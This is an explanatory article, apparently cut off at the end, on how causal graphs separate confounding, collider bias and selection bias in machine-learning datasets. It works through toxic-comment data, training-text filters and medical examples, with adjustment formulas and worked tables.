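# Confounding, collider and selection bias in machine-learning datasets: how causal graphs tell them apart and what each requires

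## What does a causal graph say about a dataset?

Confounding, collider bias and selection bias can each make a dataset misleading about how two variables are related. Confounding arises when the variables share a cause. Collider bias arises when an analysis holds fixed something that both variables affect. Selection bias arises when a dataset covers only part of the population in question. Any of the three can produce the same table of numbers, but their remedies conflict, because adjusting for a common cause removes a false association and adjusting for a common effect creates one. Researchers can tell them apart with causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. They also use these graphs to estimate what an intervention would do and to judge whether a model trained on one dataset will predict well in another population, although a dataset may be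 suitable for only one of these purposes.

Civil Comments is a typical case. Developers use this public archive of nearly two million reader comments, from a commenting platform that closed in 2017, to train classifiers that detect toxic language. Human annotators rated each comment. In *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023) count 7.99% of all comments as toxic, but 28.28% of those that annotators tagged as mentioning homosexual people. The figure is 22.56% for heterosexual people and 13.66% for women. All the models they trained on the archive learned to associate identities with insults to some extent, and tended to rate harmless comments about a community as toxic.

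Part of the gap may be a direct effect, if annotators judge the same remark more harshly when it names a group. A common cause could also produce it. Some news stories attract both talk about sexuality and abuse, which fits the high figure for mentions of heterosexual people. The gap could also appear if an analyst studied only a moderation queue that takes in nearly every comment that both names a group and sounds abusive, plus a small random sample of everything else. Inside the queue, naming a group and sounding abusive would be correlated even if they were unrelated on the platform. Finally, annotators tagged only about 450,000 of the comments for identity. If that batch contained more than its share of toxic comments, comparing a tagged group with the whole archive would overstate the gap. The percentages alone fit all of these explanations.

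### Nodes, arrows and missing arrows

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first may directly affect the second. A variable does not cause itself, so following the arrows from a node never leads back to it, and the graph is therefore called a directed acyclic graph (DAG). A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its descendants are the nodes that can be reached from it by following the arrows. A path is any route along the arrows that visits no node twice, regardless of which way each arrow points. On a causal path, all the arrows point forward. A back-door path starts with an arrow into the treatment, the variable whose effect is being studied, and these paths determine which common causes need adjustment.

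Drawing an arrow in a causal graph assumes little, because the effect it allows for may be tiny or zero. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) explains that a missing arrow is a claim of zero direct influence. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) adds that a graph is causal only if it includes every common cause of any two of its variables, measured or unmeasured. Omitting a variable therefore assumes that it is not a common cause of any two variables in the graph.

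### Chain, fork and collider

Any path of two or more arrows consists of three-node junctions, and these come in just three shapes.

In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are generally associated, and conditioning on B removes the association. Suppose the hour of the day affects how bright a photograph is, and brightness affects whether a classifier misreads it. The error rate then varies with the hour. If the hour affects errors only through brightness, this variation disappears among photographs of equal brightness.

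In a fork, A ← B → C, A and C are also associated until we condition on B, but here the association arises because B causes both. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, smoking leads people to carry matches and also causes lung cancer. People who carry matches therefore get lung cancer more often than people who don't, but among smokers alone, or non-smokers alone, carrying matches doesn't predict lung cancer.

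A collider, A → B ← C, behaves the opposite way. A and C start out independent and become associated once the analyst conditions on B. In Hernán and colleagues' example, an inherited gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease, and the two are unrelated in the population. Among heart patients, however, smoking is more common in those without the variant, since something else must account for their disease. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, uses the common name for this, "explaining away". The association can also be positive. This happens in the moderation queue described above because a comment with both features is far more likely to get in than a comment with either one alone.

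Conditioning on a consequence of the collider has the same kind of effect. If doctors prescribe a diuretic for heart disease, restricting the study to people who take the diuretic also creates an association between the gene variant and smoking, because people who take it are more likely to have heart disease.

### d-separation

Larger graphs need a rule that combines the junctions. The rule is d-separation, with the d standing for "directional", and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, state it in the standard form. A set of nodes C blocks a path if the path contains at least one of the following:

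1. a chain or a fork whose middle node is in C;
2. a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in C.

C d-separates two variables if and only if it blocks every path between them. The two variables are then independent given C in every probability distribution that the graph can generate.

A five-node graph for the comments illustrates the rule. Let T be the topic of the article a comment appears under, M whether the comment mentions a group, Y whether it is toxic, R whether it enters the moderation queue, and S whether it ends up in the dataset. The arrows are T → M, T → Y, M → R, Y → R and R → S. Omitting an arrow from M to Y assumes that mentioning a group does not in itself make a comment toxic. Two paths connect M and Y, one through the topic and one through the queue.

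| Conditioning on | M ← T → Y | M → R ← Y | M and Y are |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | open | blocked | associated |
| T | blocked | blocked | independent |
| R | open | open | associated |
| T and R | blocked | open | associated |
| T and S | blocked | open | associated |

The last row depends on the clause about descendants, because S lies on neither path but is a descendant of the collider R. An analyst who has only the dataset sees only comments with S = 1. Even after adjusting perfectly for topic, the analyst would find mentions and toxicity associated, although neither affects the other under this graph.

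If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are independent, but an open path does not guarantee that they are associated, because two open paths with opposite effects can cancel out. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such cancellation occurs. Wang and colleagues note that exact cancellation has probability zero when the strengths of the effects vary freely within a graph, but near-cancellations can make up a substantial share of the possible combinations of strengths. In a finite sample, a near-cancellation looks much like independence, so a test that finds no association is weaker evidence for a missing arrow than it may seem.

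### Seeing and doing

The conditional probability P(y | x) gives the distribution of Y among units that happen to have X = x, whereas P(y | do(x)) gives the distribution Y would have if someone set X to x for every unit. Pearl defines P(y | do(x)) by replacing the mechanism that normally determines X with the constant x and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. On the graph, this means erasing the arrows into X. A randomized experiment measures the same quantity because random assignment replaces whatever used to determine the treatment.

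The comments again serve as an illustration, with invented figures and only T, M and Y. Suppose half of all comments stand under heated articles, where 30% mention a group and 20% are toxic. Under calm articles 10% mention a group and 4% are toxic. Within each kind of article, mentions and toxicity are unrelated. The two quantities are then

P(y | m) = Σₜ P(y | m, t) P(t | m)

P(y | do(m)) = Σₜ P(y | m, t) P(t)

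and they differ only in how they weight the topics. Of the comments that mention a group, three-quarters come from heated articles, so 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 4% = 16% are toxic. The corresponding figure for the remaining comments is 11%. If an experimenter decided by coin flip which comments mention a group, half of those comments would stand under heated articles, and 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12% would be toxic. The figure for comments without a mention would also be 12%. A classifier that has to flag comments on this same platform can make legitimate use of the gap between 16% and 11%. Someone who wants to know whether naming a group makes a comment toxic needs the second pair of numbers, which shows no effect.

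The do-expression has a definite value only if the intervention is well defined. Wang and colleagues cite obesity as a classic ill-defined treatment. Text has the same problem, perhaps more severely. An experimenter can insert a mention of a group as a neutral noun or as a slur, and "do(mention)" covers both until the experimenter specifies the edit.

### The selection variable S

A dataset contains only the units that were selected into it, and a causal graph can represent that selection with its own node. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013) follows Gregory Cooper in pairing each measured variable with a second variable that equals 1 if the value was recorded and 0 otherwise. When each unit is either recorded in full or left out entirely, a single such variable, S, is enough. Arrows run into S from the variables that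 affect a unit's chance of inclusion. If people with more education are more likely to answer a questionnaire about education, for example, the graph has an arrow from education to S. If units are selected purely at random, no other variable has an arrow into S and the selection introduces no bias.

Unlike with an ordinary variable, the analyst has no choice about conditioning on S. The data can show whether X and Y are independent given S = 1, but not, by themselves, whether they are independent in the target population. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson point out that a larger sample does not help, because it comes from the same selected group. In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) use the same node to work out which facts about the target population can still be determined from the selected data.

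### Forms of conditioning in practice

Building a dataset involves conditioning, though few people who do it would call it that. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (2016) groups stratifying, subsetting and statistical adjustment together because each can produce collider bias. Machine learning has its own versions of all three.

Filtering is the most common form of selection. The pipeline for Dolma, a large corpus for training language models, includes a hate-speech classifier trained on an earlier set of labelled comments. When tested on *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, that classifier scored 7.81% of the examples as toxic, although annotators had judged all of them harmless. HateBERT, a model trained on abusive Reddit posts, scored 31.16% as toxic. A corpus filtered this way is conditioned on the classifier's output, which depends on dialect and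 vocabulary as well as on hostility.

Rebalancing the classes is a milder kind of filtering. For training, Duchêne and colleagues kept every comment with at least one toxic label and a random 10% of the others, so about half of the training set had a toxic label. A causal graph shows this selection as an arrow from toxicity to S. They did not rebalance the test set.

Stratifying means computing a result separately within groups. For example, an evaluator might report a classifier's accuracy only on comments that mention a given identity. Adding a control variable to a regression does the same thing through a formula, and so does giving a model an extra input, because the model's predictions are then conditional on that input.

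Restricting which units are collected conditions the dataset before any analysis begins. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* describes a hypothetical class of medical students who look for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis. The example assumes that no link exists. Students who read 10,000 randomly chosen charts find a risk ratio of 1.0. Others save time by using only charts from the rheumatology clinic, find a ratio below 1, and conclude that gout might protect against rheumatoid arthritis. Either disease can bring a patient to the clinic, so attendance is a collider, and using only the clinic's charts conditions on it.

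### Where the graph comes from

The clinic example goes back to Berkson (1946), who pointed out in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* that two diseases with no association in the population can be associated among hospital patients. The geneticist Sewall Wright had been drawing path diagrams since the 1920s. In the 1980s Judea Pearl and his collaborators worked out d-separation. Pearl later introduced the do notation, for which the epidemiologist James Robins already had an equivalent in 1986. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1993) set out axioms linking graphs to probabilities, and algorithms that search for graphs that fit the data. Hernán and colleagues credit Pearl and this book with first describing selection bias in terms of graphs.

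Algorithms that search for a causal graph in data still need assumptions. The chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C both imply only that A and C are independent given B, so no independence test on observational data can distinguish them, however many rows there are. The collider A → B ← C implies a different independence. A whole graph usually has some testable consequences too. The graph for the comments, for example, implies that topic and queue are independent given mention and toxicity, and data from the entire platform could refute that. But passing such tests does not establish that a graph is correct, because other graphs pass them too.

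Pearl argues that association with both the treatment and the outcome is not enough to define a confounder, because a variable on the causal path between them is also associated with both. Adjusting for a variable on that path would remove part of the effect under study. Whether a column of the dataset is a confounder or lies on the causal path depends on the direction of an arrow in the graph, and the analyst has to supply that direction from knowledge of how the data came about.

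## When must a common cause be adjusted for, and how?

Once an analyst has settled which way the arrows point, the graph determines which variables need adjustment. The standard test is the back-door criterion, which Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, stated for a treatment X and an outcome Y. A set of variables Z satisfies it if

1. no variable in Z is a descendant of X, and
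2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

Pearl proved that any such set makes the effect of X computable from observational data, through the adjustment formula

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

The analyst finds the distribution of Y among units with X = x at each level of Z, then averages these distributions, weighting each by its level's share of the whole population.

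Ordinary conditioning would use the weights P(z | x) instead, as in the earlier example of heated and calm articles. In the textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) derive the weights P(z) for a graph in which Z affects both X and Y. An intervention on X removes the arrow from Z to X. It does not change how Z is produced or how Y responds to X and Z, so P(z) and P(y | x, z) stay the same. With the arrow gone, Z and X are independent, so the units with X = x have the same mix of Z as the population. Under the intervention, P(z) therefore replaces P(z | x).

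### A worked example

Suppose a platform has two forums of equal size, one for politics (Z = 1) and one for cooking (Z = 0). In the politics forum, 80% of comments mention an identity group (X = 1) and 40% are toxic (Y = 1). In the cooking forum, the figures are 20% and 10%. Mentioning a group has no effect on toxicity, so the only path between X and Y is X ← Z → Y. A thousand comments would divide as follows.

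| Comments | Number | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, with a mention | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Politics, without | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Cooking, with a mention | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Cooking, without | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Both forums, with a mention | 500 | 170 | 34% |
| Both forums, without | 500 | 80 | 16% |

The raw gap of 18 percentage points exists only because four-fifths of the comments with a mention come from the politics forum, compared with one-fifth of those without one. The adjustment formula gives each forum a weight of one half in both groups. The adjusted rate is therefore 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, with or without a mention.

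The same calculation can run through weights on individual comments. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell rewrite the formula as

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(x, y, z) / P(x | z)

which amounts to counting each comment 1/P(x | z) times. This is inverse probability weighting, and the probability of treatment given Z is called the propensity score. A comment with a mention counts 1.25 times if it comes from the politics forum and 5 times if it comes from the cooking forum. The 500 comments with a mention then stand for 1,000, of which 160 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 250 are toxic, again 25%.

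Adjustment can also reverse the sign of an association. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use figures for 700 patients who chose for themselves whether to take a drug. The recovery rate among men was 93% with the drug and 87% without it, and among women it was 73% with the drug and 69% without it. In the pooled data the drug looks harmful, with a recovery rate of 78% for those who took it and 83% for those who did not. This is because most of those who took it were women, who recovered less often than men with or without the drug. Adjusting for sex gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it, a benefit of five percentage points.

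### How good is the advice to "condition on confounders"?

That advice works for the two forums, but it is both too demanding and too loose as a general rule.

Nobody needs to measure the common cause itself if adjusting for some other variable blocks the path. Suppose the forums differ in toxicity only because bad-tempered people prefer the politics forum, while the forum affects whether a comment mentions a group. The common cause is now temper, which no dataset records, and the back-door path is X ← forum ← temper → Y. Adjusting for the forum still blocks this path, and the table and the adjusted 25% do not change. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, work through this case and the one in which the measured variable lies between the hidden common cause and the outcome. In a linear model with standardized variables, the unadjusted regression coefficient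 equals the true effect plus the product of the strengths of the arrows along the back-door path. Adding the measured variable to the regression removes that product in both cases.

A variable can also need adjustment without directly causing the outcome. Cinelli and colleagues point out that a common cause of the treatment and a mediator (a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome) also confounds the effect.

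The advice is too loose because whether a variable belongs in the adjustment set can depend on what else is in it. In one of Pearl's graphs, a common cause of treatment and outcome is also a collider on a longer back-door path. Adjusting for it alone is not enough because it opens the longer path, but also adjusting for one suitable variable on that path blocks it again. Greenland, Pearl and Robins (1999), in *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research*, found that the traditional criteria for a confounder have shortcomings when there are several candidates.

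When more than one set is sufficient, the analyst can choose the cheapest to measure or the one that gives the most precise estimate. For precision, Cinelli and colleagues recommend variables close to the outcome over variables close to the treatment. Adjusting for a cause of Y reduces the unexplained variation in Y, while adjusting for a variable that affects only X reduces the variation in X that the estimate depends on.

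Randomisation removes the need to adjust for common causes because it leaves no back-door paths. The empty set therefore satisfies the back-door criterion, and the adjustment formula reduces to P(y | x). Investigators often adjust in randomised experiments anyway to reduce chance variation between the groups.

### Why mediators stay out

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell follow their drug example with another in which the third variable is blood pressure at the end of the study. The drug affects blood pressure, which affects recovery. No arrow enters the treatment in this graph, so the unadjusted comparison is correct. Adjusting for blood pressure would give the answer for a different graph, in which blood pressure leads people to seek treatment.

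A similar mistake can occur in content moderation. Suppose someone asks whether mentioning a group makes moderators more likely to remove a comment, and such comments attract more user reports, which lead to removals. The number of reports is then a mediator, though it may look like a confounder because it is correlated with both mentions and removals. Comparing only comments with equal numbers of reports leaves out the part of the effect that runs through reports, which Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias. If the whole effect runs through reports, adjusting for them in a linear model gives an estimate of zero.

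Adjusting for a consequence of the mediator also removes part of the treatment's effect from the estimate. By Cinelli and colleagues' formula, if the treatment affects the mediator with a standardized strength of 0.5 and the mediator affects its consequence with a strength of 0.8, controlling for the consequence removes 57% of the effect. This could easily happen by accident in a dataset with many columns, because a column's link to the mediator may not be obvious.

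Sometimes the question is about the effect that remains when the mediator is held fixed. A platform might want to know whether its moderators react to the mention itself, apart from any reports. It then needs the controlled direct effect, which is the change in removals when one intervention changes the mention and another keeps the number of reports constant. Adjusting for reports can estimate this effect, but only if no unmeasured variable affects both reports and removals. If sarcasm affects both, for example, adjusting for reports creates an association between mentions and sarcasm, because reports are a common effect of the two.

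The ban on descendants of X is slightly stricter than necessary. Correa, Tian and Bareinboim (2018) note in *Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases* that certain descendants can enter the set without making it invalid. One example is a variable that X affects but that has no influence on Y and shares no other cause with Y. Including it reduces precision somewhat and has no benefit, so following the simpler rule loses little here.

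### Unmeasured confounders and noisy proxies

Often no available set of variables blocks every back-door path. More data of the same kind will not remove the remaining bias, and controlling for more variables can increase it. Cinelli and colleagues describe a variable that affects only the treatment, in a graph where an unmeasured confounder affects both treatment and outcome. In a linear model, controlling for that variable divides the existing bias by 1 − λ², where λ is the strength of its effect on the treatment. At λ = 0.8, the bias becomes 2.8 times as large. A policy of controlling for every variable that predicts the treatment would therefore include the variables that increase the bias most.

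When a confounder is unmeasured, analysts can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how far the estimate would move if the confounder had a given strength. Occasionally, they can instead use a mediator to estimate the effect. Pearl considers the effect of smoking on lung cancer when an unobserved gene might cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene influences tar only through smoking, the data determine the effect. The analyst estimates how smoking changes tar, then how tar changes cancer after adjusting for smoking, and combines the two. This front-door method replaces the assumption of no hidden confounder with strong assumptions about the mediator, which few datasets are likely to satisfy.

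More commonly, the analyst measures the confounder imperfectly. Suppose the forum labels in the worked example are lost, and a classifier guesses the forum correctly 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to mentions or toxicity. Among comments with a mention, 39.2% of those assigned to politics and 19.2% of those assigned to cooking are toxic. Among comments without a mention, the rates are 30.8% and 10.8%. Averaging across the two assigned forums with equal weights gives toxicity rates of 29.2% with a mention and 20.8% without. The true effect is zero, so the 8.4-point difference is all bias, nearly half of the original 18 points. A classifier that is right 95% of the time still leaves 4.8 points.

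Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, prove that using an imperfect proxy for a confounder in the adjustment formula gives a biased estimate, except in special cases. In the causal graph, the path through the true confounder stays partly open. Correction methods exist, but they require knowing how often the proxy is wrong, which usually means having the true value for at least some units.

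### When one value of X never occurs

The adjustment formula uses P(y | x, z) for every level of Z in the population, which is undefined at any level where no unit has X = x. Positivity is the requirement that each value of X has a probability above zero at every level of Z that occurs. If every comment in the politics forum mentioned a group, the data could not show how toxic politics comments are when they don't mention one. An analyst could restrict the conclusion to the cooking forum or let a regression extrapolate from cooking to politics, but the extrapolated answer would come from the regression's assumptions rather than the comments.

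Near-violations are also a problem. If 99% of politics comments mentioned a group, each of the remaining 1% would count 100 times under inverse probability weighting, and a few unusual comments could determine the result. Analysts commonly clip extreme weights, which introduces some bias, or drop the units that have them, which changes the population the answer applies to.

Adjusting for another variable may block another back-door path, but it also makes positivity harder to satisfy, because it divides the data into smaller groups that are more likely to lack one value of X.

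### Text as a stand-in for a confounder

The noisy-proxy and positivity problems are both acute when researchers try to recover missing confounders from text. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020) review this practice in *Text and Causal Inference*. Their running example is the effect of smoking on life expectancy. Occupation may influence both, and a researcher without employment records might infer occupation from people's social media posts. In other studies, the language itself is the confounder. For instance, the topic of an academic article can affect both which gender readers assume its author to be and how many citations it gets.

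Some researchers name a confounder and train a classifier to detect it in the text. Others condition on a numerical summary of all the text and assume that it captures every confounder. In one study in the review, Kiciman and colleagues estimated the effect of alcohol use on college success from the Twitter posts of more than 63,000 students. They had no demographic data, so they adjusted for word counts in earlier posts. Keith and colleagues caution against using all available text without human validation, because nobody can then diagnose the errors. They also ask whether the same text could encode both confounders and colliders, in which case adjusting for all of it would remove one bias and add another.

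Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019) point out in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* that adjustment needs only the parts of a text that predict the treatment and the outcome. A model can therefore make better use of limited data by learning a summary that keeps those parts and discards the rest. The method still assumes that the text fully captures the confounding, and no summary can account for a confounder that the text's writer never mentioned.

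Weld, West and colleagues (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounders with Text*, tested these methods against known effects in 648 experiments on Reddit and Twitter histories. They divided users at random into two classes, added invented posts about illness or loneliness mostly to one class, and simulated treatments and outcomes that depended on the class. The class was therefore a confounder, and the posts were a proxy for it. In a test where the true average effect was zero, eight of the nine methods gave estimates significantly different from zero. This test was hard because the effect was large and positive in one class and equally large and negative in the other, so any error in balancing the classes would show up as an effect. But the simulations had only one confounder with two values, and real data are unlikely to be so simple. Methods based on topic models, which summarise a text by its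 themes, sometimes did no better than making no adjustment.

Weld and colleagues also found that predicting the treatment accurately is a poor indicator of good adjustment. When they widened the gap between the two classes' treatment rates, the models predicted treatment better but estimated its effect worse. If a model can nearly always tell treated users from untreated ones, the two groups barely overlap. In machine learning, by contrast, higher accuracy on held-out data normally means a better model.

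Irrelevant words can also push estimated propensity scores towards 0 or 1, even when treated and untreated patients overlap well on the real confounder. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) used notes on intensive-care patients with sepsis and simulated a treatment that depended only on whether certain infection-related words appeared. Two earlier methods that use the whole note gave 29% and 31% of patients an estimated propensity score below 0.03 or above 0.97. Their method, which keeps a small set of words chosen so that the errors in predicting treatment and outcome are unrelated, cut the share to 11%. Average error fell in the estimates that use propensity scores, but not in those based on an outcome model alone. The test favours a method that selects words, because the simulated confounder was a handful of keywords.

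Their analysis of real treatment decisions in the same records, on whether intravenous fluids affect readmission to intensive care, shows more directly how adding text can reduce overlap. With structured variables such as age and laboratory results, 8% of propensity scores were extreme. Adding the notes raised this to 20%, and selecting words reduced it to zero. The resulting estimate, from a method that combines propensity scores with an outcome model, was that fluids reduced readmission by 2.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4.1. This is too imprecise to establish whether fluids help. Better overlap also does not show that the selected words include every confounder.

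Chen and colleagues address the opposite problem, a confounder that nobody has labelled for any patient. In their motivating case, doctors choose between two kinds of drug for a stroke, and an irregular heartbeat affects both the choice and the outcome but is missing from the structured records. They infer two proxies for it by having different language models read separate notes, such as a nurse's note and an echocardiogram report. If the proxies are related only through the true confounder and the recorded ones, and neither affects the treatment or the outcome, proximal causal inference can recover the treatment's effect even though both proxies contain errors. Roughly, what the two proxies have in common reveals the confounder, and unrelated errors do not accumulate into bias.

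The choice of text matters because a discharge summary, for example, describes what happened after treatment, so a proxy drawn from it may depend on the treatment or the outcome. Two proxies from the same note also share that note's quirks. In a fully simulated test with a true effect of 1.3, Chen and colleagues got estimates of 1.30 and 1.34 with separate texts, and 1.43 and 1.41 when both proxies came from the same text. The required independence can't be tested without the missing confounder, so the researchers propose a rough check on how strongly the two proxies are associated. Too weak an association suggests that the models learned nothing, and too strong a one suggests another shared source. In tests with real notes and simulated treatments, the two settings that passed the check had low bias. In one that failed, patients' other illnesses, such as lung cancer, affected both notes.

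A further problem arises when the treatment is a property of the text, such as whether a comment mentions an identity group. Conditioning on the entire comment then fixes whether it contains a mention, so the propensity score is always 0 or 1 and positivity fails. The analyst has to separate the mention from everything else in the comment that might affect toxicity. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, found substantial bias in naive estimates for this reason, even in experiments where a language model generates the texts to vary one feature. A model asked to add a feature tends to change other things too, so their method corrects for those changes statistically after the texts are generated.

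## Why does adjusting for a common effect create bias?

Holding a variable fixed makes its causes predictive of each other, even if they were independent before. Suppose a filter for training text keeps every document that is informative, well written, or both, and that each quality occurs independently with probability 0.5. A thousand documents would divide as follows.

| Documents | Number | Kept |
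|---|---|---|
| Informative, well written | 250 | 250 |
| Informative, badly written | 250 | 250 |
| Uninformative, well written | 250 | 250 |
| Uninformative, badly written | 250 | 0 |

Before filtering, half of the well-written documents and half of the badly written ones are informative. Among the 750 documents that the filter keeps, all the badly written ones are informative, but only half of the well-written ones are. Filtering has changed the correlation between being well written and being informative from 0 to −0.5.

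The correlation comes from the 250 documents that the filter removed, all of which were badly written and uninformative. The well-written documents are exactly as informative as before. If a kept document is badly written, we can conclude that it is informative, because the filter would otherwise have rejected it. This is explaining away, as in the earlier example of the heart patients.

Statisticians call the effect Berkson's paradox when it appears in a selected sample, as in Berkson's hospital data. It seems paradoxical because people look for a mechanism behind the correlation, such as good stylists having less to say, and here there is none. The correlation can still help a model that only has to predict which kept documents are informative. Selection can also bias a dataset without any collider.

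### Colliders as control variables

The same association appears if the analyst keeps all 1,000 documents and adds the filter's decision to a regression. Regressing informativeness on writing quality alone gives a coefficient of zero, and adding the decision changes it to −0.5. The second regression compares only documents with the same decision, and because the rejected documents are all badly written, the estimate comes entirely from the kept ones. With the adjustment formula, the analyst would at least have noticed a problem, because no well-written documents were rejected and positivity therefore fails.

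*Gene-environment dependencies lead to collider bias in models with polygenic scores* describes a study by Day and colleagues of sex and gene variants associated with height. The variants lie outside the sex chromosomes, so they should be unrelated to sex, but sex and the variants both affect height. Including height as a covariate produced a robust association between sex and the variants.

In many studies, the treatment and a hidden cause of the outcome both affect the collider. Cinelli and colleagues use this structure to explain the birth-weight paradox. Smokers' babies die more often than non-smokers' babies, but among babies with low birth weight the comparison reverses. Smoking, birth defects and malnutrition can all cause low birth weight. If a low-birth-weight baby's mother did not smoke, a birth defect or malnutrition is more likely, and these may be more dangerous than smoking.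 Comparing babies of similar weight would then make smoking look protective.

### Consequences of a collider

Now suppose the filter's decisions are lost, but a public mirror site carries 80% of the documents the filter kept and 20% of those it rejected. Presence on the mirror is a descendant of the collider. The mirror has 200 documents from each of the three kept groups and 50 with neither quality. Of its badly written documents, 80% (200 of 250) are informative, compared with 50% of the well-written ones. The gap is 30 percentage points, down from 50 when the analyst could see the filter's decisions. Cinelli and colleagues describe controlling for a descendant as partially controlling for the collider.

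Among documents missing from the mirror, the gap is just as large but reversed, with 20% of the badly written ones and 50% of the well-written ones informative. Absence from the mirror suggests that the filter rejected a document, and rejected documents have neither quality. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, prove that this reversal is general when each of two causes can produce the effect without the other. The causes become negatively related given indirect evidence for the effect, and positively related given inconclusive evidence against it. Adjusting for mirror status with the adjustment formula makes the two gaps partly cancel and leaves an association of −9 points, so a small adjusted association can hide much larger ones within the groups.

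Controlling even for a variable that only the outcome affects generally biases the estimated effect, because the outcome is a common effect of the treatment and everything else that influences it. Cinelli and colleagues note an exception when the treatment has no effect. The outcome is then not a collider between the treatment and those other influences, so a test for zero effect remains valid.

### When the association is positive, or absent

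Explaining away is the most familiar pattern, but the association can also be positive, as it was in the moderation queue described earlier. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of a fire that needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. Once someone has seen smoke, evidence of either one makes the other more likely.

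*Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for two binary causes, the odds ratio among selected units equals the population odds ratio multiplied by a ratio of selection probabilities. The numerator is the probability of selection when both causes are present times the probability when neither is. The denominator is the probability when only the first cause is present times the probability when only the second is. Selection pushes the association in a negative direction if this ratio is below one and in a positive direction if it is above one. If the ratio equals one, selection leaves the odds ratio unchanged, although it can still change a risk ratio if the two variables were associated beforehand.

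Suppose a gentler filter keeps 80% of documents that are both well written and informative, 40% of those with only one of these qualities and 20% of those with neither. Because 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.4 × 0.4, the qualities remain independent among the kept documents. They are associated among the rejected documents, where 25% of the well-written ones are informative, compared with 43% of the badly written ones. An analyst who keeps all the documents and controls for the filter's decision will therefore find an association, while one who drops the rejected documents will not.

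A third cause of the common effect can reverse the sign of the bias. In an example from Druzdzel and Henrion, recast here as a filter, documents from trusted sites pass 99% of the time if they have both qualities, 80% if they have one and 60% if they have neither. The rates for other sites are 99%, 20% and 0%. Within each kind of site, the two qualities are negatively related among the kept documents. If half of all documents come from trusted sites, the pooled rates are 99%, 50% and 30%, and the relation across all kept documents is positive. An analyst who doesn't know that the filter depends on the site could easily predict the wrong sign.

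### M-bias

Many statisticians have advised adjusting for every available variable measured before the treatment, since the treatment cannot have affected it. This is usually safe, but not always. Take a graph in which one hidden cause U₁ affects the treatment X and a variable Z, and another hidden cause U₂ affects Z and the outcome Y:

X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y

With the hidden causes drawn at the top, the path looks like the letter M. It is a back-door path, but Z blocks it because Z is a collider, so the unadjusted comparison is correct. Adjusting for Z opens the path and creates M-bias. Z looks like a confounder because it is associated with both treatment and outcome.

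Cinelli and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether one person's civic engagement leads to another's. Each person's traits, such as altruism, affect their own engagement and whether the two become friends. Friendship is therefore a collider, and studying only pairs of friends can create an association between their levels of engagement even if neither influences the other.

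Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated how large the bias is in linear models with standardized variables and a true effect of zero. Let a and b be the strengths of U₁'s effects on X and Z, and c and d the strengths of U₂'s effects on Z and Y. Adjusting for Z then gives an estimated effect of

−abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

The bias is usually small because it depends on the product of four fractions. If every arrow has a strength of 0.2, the bias is −0.0016, and at 0.3 it is −0.0082. It becomes substantial only when the arrows are strong, reaching −0.32 at 0.7, which is close to the highest strength this model allows.

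### Butterfly bias

If Z also affects both the treatment and the outcome, it is a confounder as well as a collider, and the graph resembles a butterfly. Adjusting for Z closes the path X ← Z → Y but opens the one through the hidden causes, U₁ and U₂. When both are unmeasured, the analyst can't use the earlier remedy of also adjusting for a variable on the second path. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out that neither adjusting for Z nor leaving it out then gives the correct answer, so the analyst has to judge which bias is smaller.

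In Ding and Miratrix's linear model, not adjusting leaves confounding that includes a product of only two strengths, Z's effects on X and on Y. Adjusting creates a bias that is again roughly a product of four strengths. When all six arrows are equally strong and positive, their formulas give the following biases.

| Strength of every arrow | Bias without adjustment | Bias with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
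| 0.2 | 0.056 | −0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.144 | −0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | −0.143 |

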